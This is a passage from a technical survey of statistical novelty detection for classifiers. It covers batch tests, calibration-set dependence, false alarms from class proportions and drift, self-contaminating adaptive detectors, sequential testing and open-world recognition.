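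| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Predicted labels | chi-squared | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Batch or known? | trained classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The chi-squared test compares how often each predicted label occurs in the batch and in the known data. Running a separate test on each of the classifier's ten softmax probabilities worked best overall, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues because the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests is strict. This method is convenient because existing classifiers already produce these probabilities. But like detectors that use confidence, it can miss new objects that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class.

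The results were much weaker when a shift affected only part of the batch. The next table gives the share detected from the softmax probabilities.

| Share of images affected | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The limit on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap explains part of this. With ten probabilities and 10% of images affected, the test needs about 300 images to reach the alarm level even when the separation is complete, and most of these shifts produced far less separation. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may suit such cases better.

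### Searching for a held-out class

Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSciDACT*, tested batches for unseen classes. They trained an encoder on the known classes with a contrastive loss, a form of metric learning. The embeddings had only four dimensions, because tests that learn a distribution need far more data in high dimensions. They then mixed a small share of a held-out class into a batch of known inputs and compared the batch with a larger reference sample.

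| Data | Held-out class | Batch size | Novel fractions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle jets (simulated) | Higgs boson decays | 10,000 | 0.1% to 2% |
| Gravitational-wave recordings | bursts of white noise | 4,000 | 0.5% to 10% |
| Synthetic clusters | one cluster | 2,000 | 0.5% to 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | automobiles | 1,800 | 1% to 10% |
| Microscope images of tissue | fatty liver disease | 500 | 2.5% to 20% |
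| Butterflies | hybrids of two subspecies | 100 | 5% to 20% |

Their test, the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), trains a function $f$ to estimate the logarithm of the ratio between the batch's density and the reference density. Where the batch has twice as many inputs as expected, $e^f$ should be 2. If $w$ is the expected batch size divided by the reference size, the test statistic is

$$t = 2\left[\sum_{\text{batch}} f(x) - w \sum_{\text{reference}} \big(e^{f(x)} - 1\big)\right]$$

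The statistic $t$ is large when $f$ is high on batch inputs but not on reference inputs. Bright-Thonney and colleagues turned $t$ into a p-value by repeating the procedure on 500 batches that contained only known classes.

The test reached z-scores of about 3 or more with novel fractions as low as 1%. In the gravitational-wave data, the held-out signals formed a dense patch beside a region that known signals already occupied. A detector for single inputs would struggle because each embedding looks ordinary, but the batch test could detect that there were more of them than expected. On every dataset in the main comparison except the synthetic clusters, NPLM clearly beat a test that sums Mahalanobis distances. The synthetic clusters are normally distributed, which suits that distance.

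Counting outliers with a strict threshold works only if novel inputs fall beyond it, as the tissue images show. Bright-Thonney and colleagues also tried a detector that draws a boundary around the known embeddings and counts the images outside it. The detector did about as well as NPLM when the boundary excluded 10% of known images, but had no power when it excluded only 1%, because the diseased tissue didn't necessarily lie outside the known region.

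These results are encouraging, but some of the reported z-scores are optimistic. NPLM needs a kernel width, which sets the size of the differences it can detect. The main results show the best of six widths, which someone searching for an unknown class couldn't identify in advance. Averaging the p-values over all six removes the need to choose but usually reduces power. With 500 known batches, the highest z-score that can be measured directly is about 2.9, so larger values rely on a fitted chi-squared curve.

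The CIFAR-10 encoder also started from a network trained on ImageNet, which contains several classes of car, so automobiles were not entirely new to it. NPLM was not always the best test. MMD did better on the small batches of tissue images, and the Mahalanobis test did best on the butterflies, where the hybrids formed a clearly separate cluster.

### When all the p-values share a calibration set

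Another way to test a batch is to combine the conformal p-values of its inputs, each of which ranks an input's novelty score among the calibration scores. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, adds their logarithms:

$$T = -2\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_i$$

If all $m$ inputs are known and their p-values are independent, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. The user raises an alarm when $T$ exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution.

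Bates and colleagues proved that this test fails because the p-values share a calibration set, which makes them dependent. The correlation between any two of the transformed p-values is $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration inputs, so it is less than 0.01 when $n$ is 100. But a batch of $m = 300$ inputs contains 44,850 pairs, and their correlations together multiply the variance of $T$ by about $1 + m/n$, which is 4.

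As both samples grow, the actual false alarm rate of a test designed for 5% approaches the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $1.645/\sqrt{1 + m/n}$.

| Batch size divided by calibration size | Real false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 12.2% |
| 3 | 20.5% |
| 10 | 31.0% |

These are averages over calibration sets. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, one calibration set in ten gives a false alarm rate of about 72% or more.

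The repair allows for the extra variance. With $\gamma = m/n$, the user raises an alarm only if

$$\frac{T + 2(\sqrt{1+\gamma} - 1)m}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}} \ge \chi^2_{2m,\,0.95}$$

where the right-hand side is the usual limit. Dividing by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$ brings the spread back to normal, and the added term keeps the average at $2m$. Without that term, the test would almost never raise an alarm. With 300 inputs in the batch and 100 in the calibration set, the repair raises the limit on $T$ from about 658 to 716. It restores the 5% rate on average, but the unluckiest 10% of calibration sets still give about 14% or more, so a larger calibration set is worth having.

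The proof also covers other sums of transformed p-values, and the same reasoning applies to the test on average scores. Resampling batches from a small calibration set shows how much batches vary, but not how far the calibration set's own average is from the true average for known inputs. Pooling the calibration scores with the batch and shuffling them, as in the MMD test, accounts for both sources of variation. Counting the scores above a threshold is also unreliable when the threshold comes from a small calibration set. With 99 calibration inputs, the real false alarm rate at a 5% threshold could easily be 9%, in which case a batch of 400 known inputs would have about 36 scores above the threshold instead of 20.

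The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure avoids the problem and also serves as a batch test. If every input in the batch is known, any flag is wrong, so the share of wrong flags is 1 whenever there is a flag. Keeping the false discovery rate at 5% therefore means at most 5% of fully known batches produce a flag, on average over calibration sets. The procedure works well when a batch contains a few very unusual inputs, but it is much less suited to a batch of dogs that each score slightly above average, because no single p-value is small enough.

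### Alarms that novelty did not cause

A batch test detects any difference from the known data, including changes in class proportions as well as unseen classes. Suppose cats score 0.6 higher than trucks and airplanes on average, because they are harder to recognise, and the calibration set has equal numbers of each. If cats make up 60% of a new batch of 400, the average score rises by 0.16 and the typical z-score is about 3.1. This batch contains nothing new, but its z-score is higher than the 2.0 from 5% novel inputs in the earlier example.

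In the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, removing images of one class was enough to trigger the test on softmax probabilities in 40% of cases with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. Bright-Thonney and colleagues avoided such alarms by giving the reference sample and the known part of each batch the same class proportions, but this usually isn't possible with a batch of unlabelled photographs. The problem is hard to remove because, as in the gravitational-wave example, an excess of ordinary-looking embeddings could come from a new class or from more objects of an old one.

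Tests on large batches also detect very small changes in conditions. Researchers collected CIFAR-10.1 to match CIFAR-10 as closely as possible, but NPLM still distinguished batches of 1,500 of its images from the original, with a z-score of 2.2 at the least sensitive of its six kernel widths. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference between the official training and test digits in MNIST. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which made no meaningful difference to the classifier. In another experiment, they used photographs of objects taken from one range of angles as the known data and photographs from the opposite side as the batch. The test detected the change, but the classifier remained accurate.

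Near-duplicates cause a different kind of error because all these tests treat the inputs in a batch as independent. If a camera takes ten almost identical photographs of each of 40 scenes, the batch of 400 contains only about as much information as 40 photographs. The standard deviation of the batch's average score is then $\sqrt{10}$ times what the test assumes, and a 5% test raises false alarms about 30% of the time. If the ten photographs are only partly alike, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the rate is still about 24%. Resampling or shuffling whole scenes instead of single photographs corrects this, but it requires a calibration set with enough different scenes.

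### Testing within predicted classes

To reduce the effect of class proportions, a user can compare inputs that received the same label:

1. Run the classifier on the batch and the calibration set, and group both by predicted class.
2. For each class, test whether the batch inputs with that label differ from the calibration inputs with that label.
3. With $K$ classes, raise an alarm if any p-value is below $0.05/K$.

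Testing each predicted class separately can also make rare novelty easier to find. In the earlier batch of 400, suppose the 380 known inputs are divided equally among cats, trucks and airplanes, and the classifier labels all 20 dogs "cat". The "cat" group then has about 147 inputs, and 14% of them are dogs. If all three classes have the same distribution of scores, the z-score of the average rises from 2.0 for the whole batch to 3.3 for this group. Testing three classes raises the z-score needed for an alarm only from 1.645 to 2.13.

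Grouping by predicted label loses its advantage if novel inputs spread over many labels or if there are too many classes. With 1,000 classes, the required z-score is 3.9, and a batch of 400 has less than one input per class on average. Grouping also only partly corrects for class proportions. If the classifier labels some trucks "cat", a batch with more trucks will have a different mixture in its "cat" group. Nor does grouping correct for fog, which changes the scores within every class. Similar changes in every class suggest fog or a new camera, while a change in only one suggests a new class, but neither pattern is proof.

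### Finding the inputs responsible

After an alarm, someone usually wants to see the new objects. In the earlier example, about 32 of the 400 inputs score above 1.645, roughly 13 of them novel and 19 known. A reviewer who checked all 32 would find about two thirds of the 20 novel inputs. With a threshold of 2.5, the reviewer would have only eight or nine inputs to check, about six of them novel.

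The count also gives a rough minimum for the novel fraction. If a share $r$ of the batch exceeds a threshold that a share $a$ of known inputs exceeds, the best estimate of the novel fraction is at least

$$\frac{r - a}{1 - a}$$

because a detector can't catch more than all of the novel inputs. With 32 of 400 inputs above a 5% threshold, this minimum is 3.2%. It is below the true 5% because some novel inputs score below the threshold, and with a batch of this size, chance alone could easily move it by a percentage point or more. It also assumes that nothing except novelty has changed.

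A classifier trained to tell the batch from known data can also rank the inputs by how confidently it assigns them to the batch. Rabanser and colleagues show the user the top-ranked inputs, which is how they noticed the leaning sixes. They also propose having a person label these inputs to check whether the original classifier gets them wrong. In their experiments, this meant labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the batch. They tried to find the responsible inputs by removing some and checking whether the p-value rose, but the results were unremarkable.

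The classifier should rank only inputs it didn't train on, since it can memorise an ordinary photograph and then confidently assign it to the batch. Two classifiers can rank the whole batch without this problem if each trains on half of the data and ranks the batch inputs in the other half.

Sometimes no ranking based on the embeddings can separate the novel inputs from the known ones. Suppose a batch of only known types would have about three inputs in a small region of the embedding space, but this batch has twelve. About nine are extra, but if novel and known inputs are spread the same way within the region, the embeddings can't show which nine. Telling them apart requires looking at the original photographs or using another encoder that separates them.

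## Updating a detector from unlabelled batches

A calibration set describes known inputs as they were when it was collected. These inputs later drift as dust settles on the lens or the light changes with the seasons. If their novelty scores gradually rise by one standard deviation, false alarms increase from 5% to 26% without any novel inputs, as in the earlier fog example.

Freshly labelled inputs would correct this, but labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to update detectors from the unlabelled inputs they receive. The most detailed study of how this can go wrong is *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026), a July preprint by one independent researcher. No replication or published criticism seems to have appeared by early October.

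Balachandran used 96 settings, each combining an encoder, a known dataset and a source of novel inputs. The encoders came from four families: image networks trained on the known classes, general-purpose image encoders such as CLIP, text encoders and document encoders. Novel inputs made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of each stream and arrived at random or in bursts.

With a threshold set on training data to give 10% false alarms, the detector flagged an average of 19.4% of test inputs from known classes. With a threshold set on held-out test data, it flagged 10.0%. Nothing in the experiment changed over time, although Balachandran calls this gap "drift". The result is therefore good evidence against setting the threshold on training data, but it doesn't measure how quickly a properly set threshold becomes inaccurate.

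### Detectors that remember what they flagged

One way to update a detector is to store the inputs it flags and treat later inputs that resemble them as suspicious. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) motivates this with a simple example. Scores for known inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those for novel inputs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 1.96 misses 47% of novel inputs. If we knew where the novel scores lay, we could lower the threshold to 1.35, which would cut the miss rate to 10% and raise false alarms to only 9%.

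The AdaODD detector starts with a memory of training embeddings and scores an input by its average distance to the nearest entries. If the score exceeds the threshold by a safety margin, the detector adds the input to the memory as a supposed outlier. It multiplies distances to supposed outliers by a weight of several times, because otherwise a stored outlier would make similar novel inputs look familiar. For example, an input at (2, 2) is 1.41 from a known entry at (1, 1). A supposed outlier at (2.5, 2.5) is only 0.71 away, but a weight of 3 raises that distance to 2.12, so the input looks more novel than it did before the detector stored the outlier.

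*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps known embeddings and supposed outliers in separate lists. An input's novelty score rises with its similarity to the outliers and falls with its similarity to the known embeddings. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, FPR95 for far novelty was 25%, compared with 54% for nearest-neighbour distance. For near novelty, it was 57%, slightly worse than the 55% for maximum logit.

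### How a memory fills with known inputs

Both methods depend on the supposed outliers being novel. If the entry at (2.5, 2.5) is really an unusual cat, AdaODD becomes more likely to flag the next unusual cat. Balachandran studied this problem with simplified versions of both methods, which add a fixed share of every batch to the memory. When novelty is rare and comes in bursts, the memory of supposed outliers fills up as follows:

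1. A batch arrives between bursts and contains only known inputs.
2. The detector still adds its fixed share. At 10% of a batch of 64, that is seven inputs, all of them known.
3. Known inputs that resemble these seven now get higher novelty scores.
4. The detector is more likely to add such inputs from the next batch, which raises the scores of still more known inputs.
5. When novel inputs finally arrive, they no longer stand out.

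In bursty streams with at most 10% novelty, more than 90% of the supposed outliers were known inputs. AUROC fell by 0.163 on average compared with the same detector without a memory. The loss was 0.114 when Balachandran repeated the experiment with new random seeds. A memory of supposedly known inputs lowered AUROC by much less, 0.026.

To model the loop, let $\rho$ be the share of wrong entries in the memory and $q$ the share of new entries that are wrong. Balachandran found that a straight line fits the relationship well:

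$$q(\rho) = c + b\rho$$

Here $c$ is the error rate with a clean memory, and $b$ measures how strongly old errors cause new ones. The fraction of wrong entries settles where $q(\rho) = \rho$, which gives $\rho = c/(1-b)$. With $c = 0.05$, 10% of entries end up wrong if $b = 0.5$, and half do if $b = 0.9$. If $b$ is 1 or more, any error rate above zero eventually fills the memory with errors.

The pooled data gave a slope of about 0.95, and Balachandran describes such detectors as "near-critical by design". But pooling exaggerates the feedback. When novel inputs are rare, the memory is contaminated and most additions to it are wrong. Neither is true of streams with frequent novelty, so a line fitted to all the streams would slope upwards even if old errors had no effect. An appendix gives separate values for each novel fraction, and the last column of the table applies the formula to them.

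| Novel fraction | Error rate with a clean memory, $c$ | Feedback, $b$ | Wrong entries in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 51% | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 17% | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.90 | 20% |

At 1% novelty, feedback has almost no effect. The memory fills with known inputs because the detector must add something from every batch, even though most contain nothing novel. Feedback matters more at 10%, where it raises the share of wrong entries from 17% to 74%.

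The published methods don't force additions in this way, so they may suffer less. AdaODD adds an input only if its score is beyond a threshold, but it computes that score from the same memory, so feedback is still possible. OODD chooses its outliers by comparing inputs with a fixed list of known embeddings. Unusual known inputs can still enter its memory when there are no novel inputs, but they don't make it easier for others to enter, and more novel inputs can later replace them.

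*TINS* (2026) describes the same kind of contamination in CLIP-based detectors that create new negative labels during use. Unusual images from known classes can produce negative labels that match those classes. In *AUTO* (2023), a larger share of novel inputs usually improved detection but sometimes harmed it by contaminating a memory of known inputs.

A contaminated memory can also recover. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) tested a memory used to classify known objects. Every entry started under the wrong class, but by the end of the stream, 66% were correct with one network and 73% with another. The classifier in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) regularly checks whether stored inputs have started to receive different labels, and can restore its original settings and memory.

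### Admitting inputs against a frozen reserve

Replacing the fixed share with an ordinary threshold would not keep the memory clean. In the earlier example with 1% novelty, 89% of flagged inputs were known, even without feedback. A safe rule must therefore be strict and must not depend on the memory. Balachandran's rule, WARDEN, works like this:

1. Before deployment, set aside a reserve of known inputs (1,500 in the paper's worked example) and never change it.
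2. Score each new input without using the memory, and compute its conformal p-value against the reserve.
3. Convert the p-value into an e-value, $e = 0.1\,p^{-0.9}$. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for known inputs, so large values are rare among them.
4. From a batch of $m$ inputs, add the $k$ with the highest e-values to the memory, using the largest $k$ for which all of them are at least $m/(\delta k)$. Here $\delta$ is the permitted share of wrong additions, such as 10%.

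With $\delta$ at 10%, an input needs an e-value of at least 10, and therefore a p-value below about 0.006. Earlier mistakes can't make this easier, which removes the feedback. In the main experiments, wrong entries never exceeded 11.1% of the memory.

The rule is also very conservative. With 1,500 reserve inputs, the highest possible e-value is about 72, so a batch of 64 adds either no inputs to the memory or at least nine. A novel input that is alone in its batch can't enter the memory, however strange it looks. The guarantee also requires the reserve to match current known inputs. Balachandran took the reserve from held-out test data, so the experiments don't test what happens when it no longer matches them.

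Even a clean memory of outliers did not help on these embeddings, and the best choice was to have none. WARDEN ranks inputs by the original score, so by design its AUROC equals that of the detector without a memory. It allots half of its allowed false alarms to flagging inputs that resemble stored outliers, which caught almost no additional novel inputs. Allotting all of them to the original score raised the share of novel inputs caught by about 11 percentage points.

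### When drift and novelty look the same

A user could instead keep the original score and update only its threshold, but unlabelled scores may not contain enough information to do this well. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive and 145 of them score above a threshold that 10% of known inputs used to exceed. There are two possible explanations:

- 950 inputs are known, of which 95 exceed the threshold as usual, and the other 50 are novel and all exceed it.
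- All 1,000 are known, and harmless drift has pushed more of them above the threshold.

If the novel scores are distributed exactly like the top 10% of the old known scores, both explanations predict the same distribution of scores. No method that uses only those scores can distinguish between the two explanations, however many inputs are scored.

To keep false alarms at 10% under the second explanation, the user must raise the threshold until only 100 of the 145 exceed it. Under the first explanation, the novel inputs are spread evenly among the 145, so the new threshold catches only 100/145 of them, or 69%. If $a$ is the permitted false alarm rate and $\pi$ the novel fraction, the ceiling on detection is

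$$\frac{a}{\pi + a(1-\pi)}$$

For $a = 0.10$ and $\pi = 0.05$, the upper bound is 0.10 / (0.05 + 0.095) = 69%. It is 92% at 1% novelty and 53% at 10%. These are worst-case values, and a detector can do better when novel inputs score higher than the tail of the known data.

Balachandran's method for updating the threshold, CDC, estimates an upper limit $u$ on the novel fraction and sets the threshold so that a share $a(1-u)$ of recent inputs exceeds it. If $a$ is 10% and $u$ is 20%, the method flags 8% of inputs. If 5% of inputs are novel, the false alarm rate is then at most 8%/0.95 = 8.4%, which occurs when every flagged input is known. In 1,695 runs where the old threshold gave a false alarm rate of at least 12%, CDC's rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. CDC typically caught about two thirds as many novel inputs as a threshold set with labels.

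CDC estimates the novel fraction by counting p-values above 0.5. Half of the known inputs should have p-values that high, so if only 45% of the stream does, the estimate is 10%, plus a margin for chance. Drift that raises the scores of known inputs makes the estimate too high, which is safe. Novel inputs with ordinary scores make it too low, so the method assumes that drift raises the estimate by at least as much as these inputs lower it.

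Balachandran presents this assumption as a way to separate the two explanations. The assumption helps control the false alarm rate, but it doesn't raise the maximum detection rate. In the example, every novel input has a p-value of about 0.1 or less, so the assumption holds under both explanations. With a perfect estimate of 5%, CDC would flag 95 of the 145 inputs and catch only 66% of the novel ones.

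Getting past this ceiling requires an assumption that rules out one of the explanations. If known inputs have not drifted, the old threshold is still right and catches all 50 novel inputs. If novel inputs score well above anything drift could produce, a higher threshold still catches them. Otherwise, the user needs labels, though perhaps only a few. If the first explanation is right, 50 of the 145 high-scoring inputs are novel, so there is only about a 1% chance that ten picked at random for labelling would all be known.

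### Testing again and again

A batch test with a 5% false alarm rate is reasonable for one batch, but running it daily on independent batches of known inputs gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days and an average of 18 false alarms a year. Balachandran's guarantees also apply to each batch separately, and the paper leaves guarantees that hold over time as an open problem.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among all future tests. For example, the test on day $t$ can be allowed $0.05/(t(t+1))$, since these amounts add up to 5% over an endless series. But the limit falls to about 0.005% by day 30, so the test soon becomes too strict to detect moderate changes.

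A running product of evidence avoids this. The product starts at 1, and the user chooses a threshold that 5% of known inputs exceed. Each input that exceeds the threshold multiplies the product by 2, and each input that doesn't multiplies it by 18/19. For known inputs, the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1, so the product doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 on known inputs is at most 1/20. The user can therefore check it after every input and stop when it reaches 20. If 5% of inputs are novel and all of them exceed the threshold, this takes roughly 160 inputs.

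The product usually shrinks while only known inputs arrive. After 1,000 of them it is typically around one 18-millionth, and novelty that starts then would take about 1,000 more inputs to detect. The CUSUM method limits this delay by resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then no longer limited to 5%, but the user can control how often false alarms happen. With an alarm level of 10,000, false alarms are on average at least 10,000 inputs apart, and the same novelty takes roughly 490 inputs to detect.

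These guarantees fail if the threshold is out of date. If more than about 7.2% of known inputs exceed a threshold that only 5% were meant to exceed, the product tends to grow, and a false alarm is certain in the long run. Conformal test martingales don't rely on a fixed threshold. They rank each input among the calibration inputs and all the inputs that have arrived since. But this comparison group also comes to include novel inputs, which makes later novel inputs look less unusual.

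### Labelling the flags and adding a class

To find out what caused an alarm, the user can group the flagged inputs by embedding distance and have a person label a few from each group. A group of dogs can become a new class, while a group of unusual cats should go into the calibration set.

Adding flagged inputs as a class without labelling them can make a classifier less accurate. Suppose a detector flags 13 dogs at (2, 0.5) and 19 unusual cats at (3.5, 0), and the mean of the cat class is (2, 0). If the user puts all 32 into a new class called "dog", the mean of that class is about (2.9, 0.2). A classifier that picks the nearest mean would then label the dogs "cat" and the unusual cats "dog". If people label the flagged inputs first, the dog mean is (2, 0.5) and the classifier labels both groups correctly.

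In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult define open-world recognition as a cycle in which a system must recognise known classes, flag unknown inputs, obtain labels for them, and add the new classes without retraining from scratch. Their method, Nearest Non-Outlier (NNO), stores the mean embedding of each class and flags an input that lies further than a fixed radius from every mean. To add a class, it stores the mean embedding of the newly labelled images.

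They tested NNO on ImageNet with the hand-designed image features of the time. In the larger experiment, they learned a distance measure from 200 classes and then added 300 more, 100 at a time. NNO improved on an ordinary nearest-mean classifier by almost 74% when the test contained 500 known and 500 unknown classes. Much of this gain comes from NNO's ability to reject images as unknown, since the ordinary classifier gets every unknown image wrong. The two methods performed about equally well when the test contained only known classes, and both became less accurate as the number of classes grew.

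Learning the distance measure from 200 classes took 22 hours, but adding a class took very little time because the measure stayed fixed. Starting with 200 classes also gave better results than starting with 50, which fits the earlier finding that more training classes produce more useful features. However, a fixed encoder limits what labelling can achieve. If the encoder gives dogs and cats the same embeddings, adding a new class mean can't separate them.

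The experiment did not test the whole cycle, because the new classes came with perfect labels from the dataset whether or not NNO would have flagged their images. Dog images that NNO would have missed were therefore still available for learning. Bendale and Boult warn that errors would compound if the system used its own test results as labels.

Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell (2026), in *AIBL*, automate part of the cycle by waiting for unfamiliar inputs to recur. Their system puts an input that resembles nothing in memory into a separate "surprise" store, where it can't affect predictions. By default, the input moves into the main memory after two later inputs match it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. This keeps out one-off oddities, but 0.3 allows an angle of up to 73 degrees between embeddings, so the matches may not show the same kind of object. Repeated inputs could also come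 from either a new class or a lasting change in how a known class looks, so a person still has to check what they are.
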